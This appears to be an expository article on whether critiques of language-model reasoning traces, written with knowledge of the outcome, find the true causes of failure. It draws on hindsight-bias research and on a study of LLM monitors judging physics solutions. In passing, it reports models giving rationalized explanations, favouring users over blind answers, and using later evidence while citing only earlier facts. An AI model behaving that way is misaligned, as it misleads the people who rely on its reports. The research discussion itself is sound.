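# Do critiques written with knowledge of the outcome identify the real causes of failure?

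## What an outcome-aware critique is and what would make it true

A trace is the step-by-step written record of a language model's attempt at a task. For a mathematics question, the trace contains the model's reasoning. When the model works as an agent, using searches and other tools, the trace also records what it did and what came back. A critic is a model that reads a trace and writes an account of what is wrong with it. Some studies call it a judge or monitor. Developers use critics because an automatic check shows only that the answer was wrong, and the trace may contain dozens of steps, most of them sound.

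Many critiques are outcome-aware, meaning that the critic knew how the attempt ended before reading the trace. An outcome-blind critique rests on the task and the trace alone. Outcome-aware critics vary in how much they know. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tell the critic that an agent failed an automatic check, but not what the check found. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* (2026) provides the reference answer (the known correct result) alongside the model's own answer and reasoning, and asks why the model failed. A critic may also have the reference solution, which is the correct working that leads to the result. *InT* (2026), a method for training a reasoning model on its own corrections, has the model check each step of a failed attempt with such a solution at hand.

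Critiques can serve as rewards for individual steps, as examples to imitate, or as text that an agent reads before its next attempt. The simplest form of training, outcome supervision, needs no critic because it rewards only a correct final result. As *VeriGate* (2026) explains, that reward is reliable when the checker is, but it gives no direct information about which steps were useful. Working out how much each step contributed is called credit assignment. One way to approach it is process supervision, which trains on whether each step is correct and can use a critic's verdicts as the rewards. *ScalePRM* (2025) uses a model's verdicts this way, and cancels the training signal where it would penalise a correct step because the solution around it failed. In *InT*, the model writes a replacement for the first incorrect step and then learns to imitate it. The few replacements that contained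 the final answer are discarded so that the answer isn't leaked to the learner. An agent can also store a critique as text and read it before its next attempt, with no change to its weights. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, lists the model itself, external tools, peer models and past episodes among the sources of such text. A wrong diagnosis may penalise a correct step if it is used as a reward, teach a needless correction if it is imitated, or leave a false rule in the agent's memory if it is stored as text.

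### A solution with three suspects

In an invented problem, a customer pays 54 euros for fourteen items, some of them pens at 3 euros each and the rest notebooks at 5 euros each. A model has to find the number of notebooks. The correct answer is six, but the model writes four steps and gets eight.

| Step | What the model writes | Success rate on continuing from here | Drop across the step |
|---|---|---|---|
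| 1 | Let p be the pens and n the notebooks, so p + n = 14. | 0.60 | – |
| 2 | Fourteen notebooks would cost 75 euros, so some of the items are pens. | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 3 | The bill gives 5p + 3n = 54. | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| 4 | Taking away 3 × 14 = 42 leaves 2p = 12, so p = 6 and n = 8. Eight notebooks. | 0 | 0.06 |

Step 2 gives the cost of fourteen notebooks as 75 euros instead of 70, but its conclusion still holds and no later step uses the 75. Step 3 attaches each price to the wrong item. Step 4 produces the wrong number, but it follows correctly from step 3 and adds no new mistake.

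The success rates come from keeping the trace up to a given step, having the same model finish the problem many times from there, and counting how often it gets the right answer. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying probability the continuation value of the partial trace. If V(t) is the value after step t, the drop across that step is V(t − 1) − V(t). *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) reverses the sign, calls the result progress, and proposes it as the reward for each step instead of judging whether the step is mathematically correct. The estimate is noisy. Eight continuations per step will usually reveal a drop of 0.52, but distinguishing 0.60 from 0.58 with any confidence takes nearly five thousand.

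The first error in this trace is step 2. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) define the first error as the earliest numbered step that commits to a false claim, whether about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. They chose this over the step most responsible for the answer because identifying that step requires a second, less reliable judgement about how each step affected the rest. The step most responsible for the wrong answer here is step 3. A reader who knows that the answer is six will look first at step 4, where the trace has an eight. To guard against this, the prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) tells the model not to pick a later step merely because the failure is more visible there.

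The damage a wrong step does depends on both how wrong it is and how much the outcome depends on it. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) formalizes this with a bound on lost success that weights the error at each decision by how sensitive the outcome is to that decision. The 75 in step 2 is plainly false, but the outcome hardly depends on what the model writes there.

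### When a step is decisive

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave a counterfactual definition of the step to blame, made for Who&When, their collection of failed agent runs. Write Z = 1 for a trace that fails and Z = 0 for one that succeeds. Step t is a decisive error if

Z(trace) = 1 and Z(trace with step t corrected) = 0.

Where several steps qualify, the earliest counts as the cause.

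Which error counts as decisive depends on what happens to the later steps once someone corrects step t, and two simple assumptions both give answers that don't fit what people mean by "cause". If the later steps stay exactly as written, correcting step 3 doesn't change the outcome, because step 4 still gives eight notebooks, and step 4 is the only decisive step. If the later steps become correct as well, correcting the harmless remark in step 2 also produces a success, so the decisive error is just the first error. This second assumption is close to the wording of Zhang and colleagues, who have the subsequent actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness".

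In a third reading, the same solver continues on its own from the corrected step. *DeFA* (2026) has its model imagine this and judge whether a correct alternative would have turned failure into success. A rerun test actually changes or redraws one step, continues from there many times, and compares the success rates. Because the solver behaves partly at random, a success rate replaces Z, and a step is decisive when changing it shifts the rate substantially. Redrawing step 3 raises the rate from 0.06 to 0.58, while redrawing step 2 raises it only from 0.58 to 0.60. On this reading, the decisive error is step 3, which matches intuition.

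Without this comparison, someone who went back to the end of step 1, redrew the false remark, and saw six in ten continuations succeed might blame step 2, even though the successes come from also redrawing step 3. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that redrawing one step also redraws every later step, so an early, irrelevant step appears to have an effect. Canale and Soulis guard against this with a placebo. They replay the agent's original action at the same point, let the agent continue, and subtract the resulting success rate from the correction's. For step 2, the placebo would succeed 58% of the time, leaving almost no effect to attribute to the correction.

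Even with a careful rerun, which step gets the blame depends partly on convention. In an example from Canale and Soulis, a worker skips the company policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, and correcting either step repairs the run. *SearchAuditor* (2026) tells its critic to blame the point where the wrong path was set, even if a rescue remained possible later. Shah blames the latest step at which a new decision still rescues the run. A critic trained on one convention will look inaccurate under another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) handles this sensibly when it compares its own labels, which mark where a run first deviated, with the decisive steps in Who&When. It counts a disagreement only when the deviation comes after the decisive step, since a deviation at or before that step is compatible with both labels.

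The drop also depends on which solver continues the solution. A more careful solver, given steps 1 to 3, might check its result against the question, find that eight notebooks and six pens cost 58 euros, and go back to fix the equation. Step 3 would hardly be decisive for that solver. Setlur and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a solver that succeeds from any step cannot be used to distinguish good steps from bad ones.

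Some failures have no decisive step. Subhnil and colleagues treat a trace as lost at the first step where the chance of success is 0.1 or lower and never rises above 0.1 again. In the notebook problem that is step 3. When they applied this rule to two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems, they found that in more than half of the incorrect traces the chance was already 0.1 or lower before the model had written anything. In others the chance stayed above 0.1 throughout and the attempt still failed. A critic told to name the step that ruined the solution will probably name one in these cases too, and whichever step it names will be wrong.

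A failure can also involve more than one error. If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. Shah divides the blame with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a step's contribution over all combinations of the others. Here it gives each step half. If either error is enough to make the run fail, no single correction helps and the formula returns nothing. Canale and Soulis found 5 failures out of 62 that none of thirteen frontier models could repair with one action, and they attribute these cases to several independent mistakes.

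### Four questions that run together

Asking whether a critique is "right" can mean asking any of four questions: whether the trace contains an error, where the error is, whether it caused the failure, and whether learning from the critique helps. Locating an error implies that one exists, but otherwise answering one question doesn't settle the others.

A critic that writes "this solution is wrong, there must be a slip in the subtraction" has reached the correct verdict without identifying the error. This is common in practice. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collected arguments about 648 short programs, half of them with a planted bug, and had programmers read the arguments that reached the correct verdict on each program. The programmers found problems in 323 of these arguments. The buggy programs were chosen because GPT-4 had missed the bug on its own. For these programs,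 GPT-4 wrote the argument after being told that there was a bug and asked to point it out, so these were in effect outcome-aware critiques. The 323 include arguments about both buggy and sound programs, so the count does not give an error rate for critiques of bugs alone, but it does show that a correct verdict guarantees little about the reasoning behind it.

The critique "Step 2 is false, fourteen notebooks cost 70 euros" is true and correctly identifies the first error, but that error isn't the cause of the failure. If the critic applied the rule strictly, a method that repairs the first incorrect step, as *InT* does, would correct step 2, for a gain of 0.02. "Step 3 swaps the prices" identifies the cause, but any test that asks for the first error would mark it wrong.

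Whether a critique helps depends less on whether it is true than one might think. The correct diagnosis of step 3 is useless on the next problem if an agent stores it in memory as "notebooks cost 5 euros". "Put your numbers back into the question before you answer" names no error and no step, but it might help more than anything else on the list, because the check would show that eight notebooks and six pens do not come to 54 euros. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) tested critiques on questions that a trained model had failed in all four attempts. Some revisions succeeded even when the critique was only a statement that the answer was wrong. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found that asking models to reflect on a failure raised pass rates for every model tested, but in 85% of 567 attempts after reflection, the model repeated the same category of failure.

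Content still matters, however. *SRPO* (2026) gave a model reflections written for other problems, in the same format, and performance on a competition mathematics exam fell back to the baseline. This rules out the possibility that any critical-sounding text improves performance. It is weaker evidence that the diagnosis needs to be correct, because a reflection written for the same problem also includes numbers and constraints copied from it, which could help even if the diagnosis is wrong.

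*RealCritic* (2025) measures a critique by the correction it enables, which answers only the fourth question. Agreement about where a run went wrong cannot replace that measure. In Canale and Soulis's experiments, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, more often than any other model. It ranked eighth of thirteen at choosing a correction that worked, although the differences between models were too small for the ranking to be firm.

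### True of the trace, true of the critic

A critique is causally accurate if the step or reason it blames did cause the failure. It is faithful if it reports what actually led the critic to its conclusion. A critique can be faithful but causally inaccurate. For example, a critic might write, "I compared the final answer with the reference, they differ, so the mistake is in step 4," and describe its own procedure accurately even though step 4 did not cause the failure.

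A critique can also blame the right step but give a made-up account of how the critic found the error. Suppose a critic sees that the third line of the reference solution reads 3p + 5n where the trace has 5p + 3n, but writes that it found the error by recomputing the bill from first principles. Such an explanation, built to fit a known result instead of being derived from the evidence for it, is a rationalization. It can be correct by luck or because the known result led the critic to the right step.

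*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. How much faithfulness matters in a critique depends on how the critique is used. If training uses only the step number to assign a reward or penalty, the second critic does no harm. If a model learns to imitate the text, it learns to describe a check that never took place. Causal accuracy and faithfulness also need different tests. Rerunning the attempt can establish causal accuracy without examining the critic, but testing faithfulness requires experiments on the critic, such as changing the answer it receives and seeing whether its stated reasons mention the influence.

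### What knowing the outcome ought to do

There is a good case that knowing the outcome makes a diagnosis more accurate, because the outcome is evidence. A critic that knows the answer is six notebooks and eight pens can check each equation in the trace against it. Step 1 passes, but step 3 fails, since 5 × 8 + 3 × 6 is 58. This mechanical check finds the decisive error, and a critic without the answer could not run it. That critic would have to work the problem again, perhaps with the same weakness that produced the mistake. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* reports that self-correction gets worse when the source of the critique has the same blind spots as the model that wrote the attempt. Recchia and colleagues gave a model the correct solution beside the flawed one and asked for the first error. The model matched the experts' annotation on 74% of a set of graduate-level science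 questions and 93% of a set of university theorem problems. They conclude that models can find errors with this help that they miss without it.

But a critic given the same answer can also produce a false explanation. Step 4 already gives six as the number of pens, so the critic can claim that the solver found the right number and then attached it to the wrong item in the last line. This explanation quotes a real line of the trace, and its proposed repair, swapping the two labels, produces six notebooks. It is still false, because under the equation in step 3, six is the number of pens. False explanations like this are easy to construct when the correct answer is known, and they are hard to catch because they lead to that answer. People have related biases. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as more predictable than it was, and outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision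 by its result instead of by what was known at the time.

Measurements do not yet show which of the two expectations is right. When Yeadon and colleagues gave eight models the certified answers to physics questions, the share of flawed solutions in which the models named the exact first error rose from 26% to 38%, but the share in which they blamed a step after the first error also rose, from 21% to 35%. Yeadon and colleagues regard the second change as consistent with working backwards from the conclusion, though not proof of it, and they grant that relying on a trustworthy answer is not irrational. Because their labels mark first errors, a critic that passes over a harmless slip like step 2 and names the step that made the solution fail also counts as late. Blaming a later step could therefore be a worse diagnosis or a better one, and telling which requires knowing what caused the failure.

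## How people and language models judge a decision once they know the result

Psychologists have studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement since the 1970s, and researchers now run versions of their experiments on language models. Some of the experiments measure hindsight bias and others outcome bias, and the two can occur separately. Suppose an agent picks the more reliable of two tools and that tool happens to fail. A critic shows hindsight bias if it says the failure was easy to foresee, and outcome bias if it accepts that the failure was unlikely but still calls the choice a mistake.

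### One war with four endings

Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The four possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Fischhoff randomly assigned the students to five groups. One group read only the passage, while each of the other four read it with an added sentence that reported a different ending as fact. Three of these four groups therefore read a false ending. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the passage.

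In Fischhoff's experiment, students read about a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas. Those who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% probability on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The probability given to a Gurkha victory likewise rose from 21% to 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff found the same pattern with a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Across six versions of the experiment, with 367 students, those who read an ending rated it more probable on average than those who read none. This was true of all 24 reported endings, with an average difference of 10.8 percentage points.

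Unlike in the first experiment, the 80 students in a second were told to disregard the ending attached to the passages and "answer as you would have had you not known what happened". They still overestimated what they would have known. In a third experiment, people also overestimated what others had known without the ending. Fischhoff concluded that people are largely unaware of how far an outcome has changed their view. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) includes this unawareness in its definition of the bias.

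Replications have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replication studies, lists three. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60, where d is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual answers. Pinto in 2024 and Seda and colleagues in 2025 did not reproduce the effect, though both also looked at depressive symptoms. Across the wider literature, the bias appears real but moderate. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. At that size, about 65% of people who know the outcome give it a higher probability than the average person who doesn't.

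### The same decision with a good or bad result

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five studies in which undergraduates evaluated other people's decisions about medical treatment or monetary gambles. In one case, a physician performs a heart bypass on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but it kills 8% of patients. Participants read either that the operation succeeded or that the man died. Because they were told the 8% death rate, they had little room to misjudge the odds, so any difference in their ratings is outcome bias, not hindsight bias.

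In Baron and Hershey's experiments, participants rated the thinking behind a decision as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. With gambles, they also rated the thinking as better when the option the person had turned down would have ended badly. When asked, participants said that outcomes should not count in such ratings, but their ratings still changed with the outcome.

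The first of the five studies had only 20 participants, each of whom judged 15 medical cases. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 people recruited online, showed the good and bad outcomes to different people, and found an effect in the same direction.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the harm was temporary or permanent. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the 112 anaesthesiologists who reviewed them judged the care more harshly in the version with permanent harm. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. Either bias could produce this result, because a reviewer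 may think that a permanent injury should have been easier to foresee, or may hold a worse result against the physician.

### How the ending changes which facts seem relevant

Fischhoff's students also rated how relevant each fact in the passage had been to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. These are average ratings from one version of the experiment, for students who had read different endings:

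| Fact in the passage | No ending | British victory | Gurkha victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses | 4.28 | 5.78 | 4.11 |
| The campaign began in November 1814 and "was not glorious" | 4.50 | 4.61 | 5.89 |
| The Gurkhas were only some 12,000 strong | 6.00 | 4.44 | 5.11 |

It makes sense that an account of a British victory would draw on the officers' new caution, and an account of a defeat on the inglorious start. The third row is harder to explain, since a small enemy army ought to matter more if the British won. Each group had only about sixteen students, so individual averages are noisy. There is stronger evidence that the ending changed which facts people considered relevant, which happened in all six versions, while the average relevance of all the facts hardly changed.

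The change in which facts seem to matter is a bigger problem for diagnosis than the inflated probabilities, because diagnosing a failure means choosing the few steps in a record that mattered. A developer who knew the usual inflation could subtract it from a probability estimate, but there is no such correction for the change in which facts seem to matter. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* quotes one explanation for this change, which is that people looking for the cause of an event concentrate on earlier facts that fit it and give little weight to those that pointed the other way. In a failed trace, a hesitant remark or an odd search query fits the failure. The same remark might be just as common in successful traces, but a critic that reads only the failed one has no reason to check.

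People who write up a case afterwards can build this selection into the record. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) compared case descriptions from medical benchmarks with records limited to what was available when the patient arrived. Five models diagnosed patients more accurately from two versions of the benchmark text than from the arrival records, by 13 and 19 percentage points, even after a model had rewritten those records as narratives in the style of the benchmark. The paper treats these gaps as an upper bound on the contribution of hindsight. A raw trace mostly avoids the problem because the solver wrote it before anyone had checked the result, but a summary of the trace by someone who knows the result does not.

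### When updating on the outcome is reasonable

Changing one's mind after learning an outcome is not always a mistake. Fischhoff raises this objection himself. He imagines a judge who has already seen four wars just like the one in the passage, and the Gurkhas won two of them. When the Gurkhas win the fifth war, the judge can reasonably put their chances above 50%. The judge might also learn something about the causes from the result, such as how much the climate hurt the British.

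How far the judge should move depends on how unsure the judge was to begin with. Let θ be the chance of the outcome, which the judge doesn't know exactly, and let E[θ] be the judge's average estimate of it. Once the outcome has happened, Bayes' rule gives

E[θ | outcome] = E[θ²] / E[θ] = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

A judge who is certain of the chance, θ, shouldn't change their estimate after learning the outcome. A move from 34% to 57%, as with the British victory, would require the judge's beliefs about θ to have a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, nearly as large as it would be if every chance between 0 and 100% were equally plausible. Someone who has never heard of the war might well be that uncertain. For a given variance, the formula produces proportionally larger moves for unlikely outcomes. Fischhoff found that unlikely endings had more impact, but either bias or learning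 could produce that pattern.

Random assignment answers part of the objection. The endings were assigned by chance, so the groups otherwise had the same evidence about the war, and the real course of history cannot explain why all four endings looked more likely to the students who had read them. But the students had no reason to doubt what they read, so it was still reasonable for them to learn something from it. The instruction to ignore the ending addresses this, because learning an outcome can't change what a person would have said before hearing it. The correct answer to Fischhoff's second question is therefore whatever the group without an ending said, and any systematic departure from it is an error. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff describes his contribution as devising tasks that separate the bias from genuine learning in this way.

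A patient's death might suggest that the physician overlooked something the description leaves out, and a harsher rating would then be fair rather than a sign of outcome bias. That inference is hard to defend for Baron and Hershey's participants, who understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision maker. But an anaesthesiologist reading a case record can't be as sure that it is complete, so some of the harsher ratings that Caplan, Posner and Cheney found may reflect a reasonable suspicion that the care was worse than the record shows.

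The same distinction applies to critics of traces. The outcome is evidence about what caused a failure, so it should influence a critic's answer to that question. It should count for very little when the critic judges whether the solver chose badly given what it had seen, because the trace already records that information. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) isolates the second question by assigning success or failure to an agent's choice of tool regardless of whether the choice was sound.

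### What reduces the bias in people

Warning people about hindsight bias doesn't seem to reduce it. Fischhoff (1977), in *Perceived Informativeness of Facts*, told some participants about the bias and asked them to avoid it, and urged others to work harder at the task. Neither approach reduced the bias. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, cite later experiments in which people could not fully imagine their own ignorance, even when explicitly told to or offered a reward.

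Estimating a risk in advance also does little to stop the outcome from influencing people's judgment. *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning* (Almeida, Nunes and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments by Kneer and Skoczeń on legal responsibility. In one, participants read about risky conduct and estimated the chance of harm before learning whether harm had followed. The two groups' initial estimates were similar, but the group that then learned of harm judged it to have been more probable and the person to be more negligent, blameworthy and deserving of punishment.

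In another experiment, each participant saw both outcomes before answering. The outcome then made little difference to any judgement except blame and punishment. Seeing both outcomes may remind people that the conduct was equally risky either way, which would reduce hindsight bias without changing their belief that causing harm deserves a heavier penalty. It may also just make the purpose of the experiment obvious, so people keep their two answers consistent.

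The more promising remedy is to have people argue for outcomes that did not happen. Slovic and Fischhoff (1977), in *On the Psychology of Experimental Surprises*, reduced hindsight bias by asking people how they would have explained the opposite result. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave neuropsychologists a case with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which one was correct. Fewer of them showed the bias if they first had to write down a reason for each diagnosis. This fits the relevance explanation, since the exercise makes people reconsider facts they had neglected because they knew the outcome. However, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found more hindsight bias in people who had to list ten thoughts about alternative outcomes than in people who listed two. Sanna and colleagues' explanation is that alternatives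 seem less plausible when they are hard to think of.

A critic could do something similar by making the best case for a second suspect step before choosing between them. This should take a model little computation, but a model that can write a convincing case for any step may not learn much from how hard it is to write one.

### Larger effects in language models

Almeida and colleagues gave Kneer and Skoczeń's material to four models from 2023, running each 100 times. When each run included only one outcome, the effects for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from d = 1.43 to 5.97 across all six judgements, compared with a maximum of 0.83 in people. Gemini Pro showed large effects on the two probability questions and no significant effect on recklessness, negligence, blame or punishment, but only 28 of its 100 responses were usable.

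Some of this gap arises because d divides the difference between groups by the spread of their answers. Model answers varied about half as much as human answers, so the same difference would produce twice the d. That would raise the largest human effect to only roughly 1.5, so it probably doesn't explain values near 6. Llama 2's results call for more caution because its estimates already differed between the two groups before it received any outcome, and hindsight cannot have caused that difference.

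Showing both outcomes helped some models and made others worse. GPT-4 gave both outcomes a 50% probability in all 99 usable runs but still assigned more blame and punishment after a bad outcome. For Claude 2.1, the effect on negligence fell from 5.77 to 1.73, but the effect on blame rose from 4.47 to 6.37. Most of Llama 2's effects grew. A remedy that works on people, or on one model, therefore needs to be retested on the model that will act as the critic. These models are also several generations old, so the size of the effects is weak evidence about current models.

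Clinical records allow a test closer to reading a trace, because they unfold in time and a model can be shown either the record up to a given point or all of it. Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*. According to Nakayashiki's summary, models shown the complete timeline shifted their judgements in a way that reflects hindsight.

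*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) examines a related problem by giving a system all the objective evidence in a hospital case, including evidence from later stages, and asking what it would decide at each earlier point. Systems sometimes rely on findings that did not exist yet. The paper counts only explicit reliance, so its count is a lower bound. A system could use a later test result to reach a diagnosis but cite only symptoms from the first day, and an auditor reading that justification would find nothing wrong.

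### Ignoring the answer or never seeing it

The simplest way to get a foresight judgement from a model that knows the outcome is to ask it to ignore the outcome. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested this with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible sequels. In separate calls, a model estimated the probability of a sequel first without knowing what had happened, then after reading that the sequel had occurred and being told to predict from the situation alone. The main comparison covered GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high setting.

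Ordinary hindsight bias would make the second estimate higher, but it was slightly lower in all four configurations. The statistical bounds put the average drop at no less than 0.3 points for Gemini at the low setting and no less than 2.4 points at the high setting, with the other two in between. Removing the instruction to ignore the outcome, while still asking for a retrospective prediction, raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates by 3.9 points. The instruction apparently made the models overcorrect, though Jhang does not identify a cause and notes that the models may have encountered these publicly available items before. Asking Gemini at the high setting for five weighted estimates instead of one moved the result more than four points in the other direction. These errors on short questions are small, and much smaller than the 2023 results would suggest, but the instruction still did not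 recover the estimates the models would have given without the outcome.

Christian and Mazor compared telling a model to ignore information with withholding that information. Their experiments concern race, gender and users' opinions, not outcomes, but the method applies to any information that a model is supposed to ignore. They wrote 65 scenarios about decisions such as whether to approve a loan or grant a promotion, and varied the race and gender of the person concerned to produce 520 prompts. They measured the difference, in log-odds of "yes" against "no", between each answer and the same model's answer to a version that omitted race and gender. A lower number means that the model came closer to the answer it gives without that information.

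| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "Decide as if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted version alongside the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the systematic preference for particular groups, but each moved the individual answers further from the blind ones. Asking the model to decide as if it didn't know, the instruction closest to Fischhoff's wording, moved them furthest. Even giving the model a redacted copy of the scenario didn't work while the original remained in the conversation.

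Unlike people, a model can send the redacted question to a fresh copy of itself. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool to do this. GPT-4.1 used the tool in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and in 35% when told to decide as if it didn't know them. The redaction was often incomplete, and a third of GPT-4.1's requests under the instruction to ignore still contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers supplied answers from properly blinded copies, the models mostly followed them. In the tests on users' opinions, the models sometimes overrode the blind answer in the user's favour. Christian and Mazor interpret this as knowing bias, because the model had seen the unbiased answer.

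Blinding a critic in the same way requires removing more than the reference answer, because a trace may also reveal the outcome by ending with an error message or the agent's apology for a failed attempt. Blinding also removes real evidence about what caused the failure, whereas race in the loan scenarios is irrelevant to the decision. Using both blind and informed critics, as Yeadon and colleagues did with physics solutions, at least shows where knowing the answer changed the diagnosis. Those cases are the most worth testing with a rerun.

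A model that isn't given the outcome may still know it from training. In *HindsightBench*, Jia (2026) gave models economic data for a given month and asked for forecasts. In one condition, the data carried a date 66 months away from the real one. When that date fell in a crisis such as that of 2008, affected models made more pessimistic forecasts, even though the numbers came from another period. This happened in all six models from 2026, in four of five from 2025, and in none of the three from 2024 that Jia could measure. Telling a model to forget doesn't solve the problem. Jia cites work by Li and colleagues in which models told to reason as if their knowledge ended earlier still showed a 52% performance gap compared with true ignorance. Withholding the reference answer to a published mathematics problem or a well-known software bug therefore doesn't guarantee an outcome-blind critique,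 because the critic may remember the solution.

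## Physics solutions checked by models that were told the answer

Comparing a critic that knows the answer with one that doesn't shows where the answer changed the diagnosis, but not whether the informed critic checked the reasoning any better. To test this, Yeadon and colleagues had the same models judge the same physics solutions with and without the reference answer, then replaced the true answer with a false one to see how far the verdicts would follow it.

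### The solutions and their labels

The questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions on which most models scored poorly when it appeared in 2025. Yeadon and colleagues kept the text-only physics questions that require several steps of reasoning and have a single exact answer, and dropped any that were ill-posed. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered the remaining 79 in numbered steps, producing 237 traces. The models made all the errors themselves, which matters because planted errors may not resemble real ones.

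Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 examined all 237 and debated their findings. The lead author combined the two sets of labels and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed each label. In the traces that both sides covered, the physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right 95.6% of the time and on whether the reasoning contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random choice. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs chose the same step 43% of the time.

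The final labels divide the traces into three groups:

- 130 clean traces, with a right answer and no error
- 83 traces with a wrong answer, all of which contain an error
- 24 traces with a right answer that hides an error

The last group best tests whether a critic reads the working, because the conclusion doesn't reveal the error. Most of the hidden errors were harmless. In eight traces the solver made a false claim while exploring or repaired it later, in seven the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip that didn't affect the result. Only two traces reached the right answer by luck. In one, part of the question asked whether a certain resonance frequency of a violin rises or falls when a mute is put on the bridge. It falls because the mute adds mass. The solver gave the right answer but argued from a drop in amplitude, which is a different quantity.

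### Five conditions

Eight models, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, acted as critics, which the study calls "monitors". For each trace, a monitor had to decide whether to flag it as containing an error. If it did, it also had to name the first false step and describe the error in one sentence.

In the first condition, the monitor saw only the question and the trace. In the second, it also saw the reference answer, with a warning that this answer was unverified and might be wrong. In the third, it was told that the same answer was known to be correct, and reminded that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step. In the fourth, it gave a verdict before seeing the certified answer, then saw that answer and could revise. In the fifth, it was invited to reconsider its blind verdict without seeing the answer. This served as a control, since models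 often change their verdicts just because they are asked again.

Yeadon and colleagues scored the verdicts by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of flawed traces that a monitor flags and the share of clean traces that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy | Flawed traces in which it named the exact first error |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 0.637 | 26% |
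| Unverified answer | 0.712 | 29% |
| Certified answer | 0.796 | 38% |
| Certified answer after a blind verdict | 0.783 | 42% |

The rise from 0.637 to 0.796 does not by itself show that the models checked the reasoning better. A program that ignored the reasoning and flagged every trace whose final answer differed from the certified one would score 0.888. It would catch all 83 wrong-answer traces and raise no false alarms, but it would miss all 24 hidden errors.

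The monitors' gains follow the same pattern. On wrong-answer traces, certification raised recall, the share of flawed traces flagged, by 0.299. Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing when it wasn't given the answer, but with the answer it flagged 96% of these traces, almost as many as Fable 5 (99%). On the 24 traces with a hidden error, recall changed by −0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030). There is no evidence that certification helped on these traces, but the group is too small to show that it did harm.

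The revised verdicts show the same difference. After seeing the certified answer, monitors flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer traces they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the hidden-error traces they had passed. Compared with the control, seeing the answer also led them to correctly withdraw an extra 41 of every 100 flags on clean traces, but to wrongly withdraw an extra 19 of every 100 on traces with a hidden error.

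### Swapping the certified answer

Wrong-answer traces and traces with a hidden error may differ in other ways, such as how serious the errors are. To control for such differences, Yeadon and colleagues tested seven of the eight monitors on fixed traces, changing only the answer that the prompt described as known to be correct.

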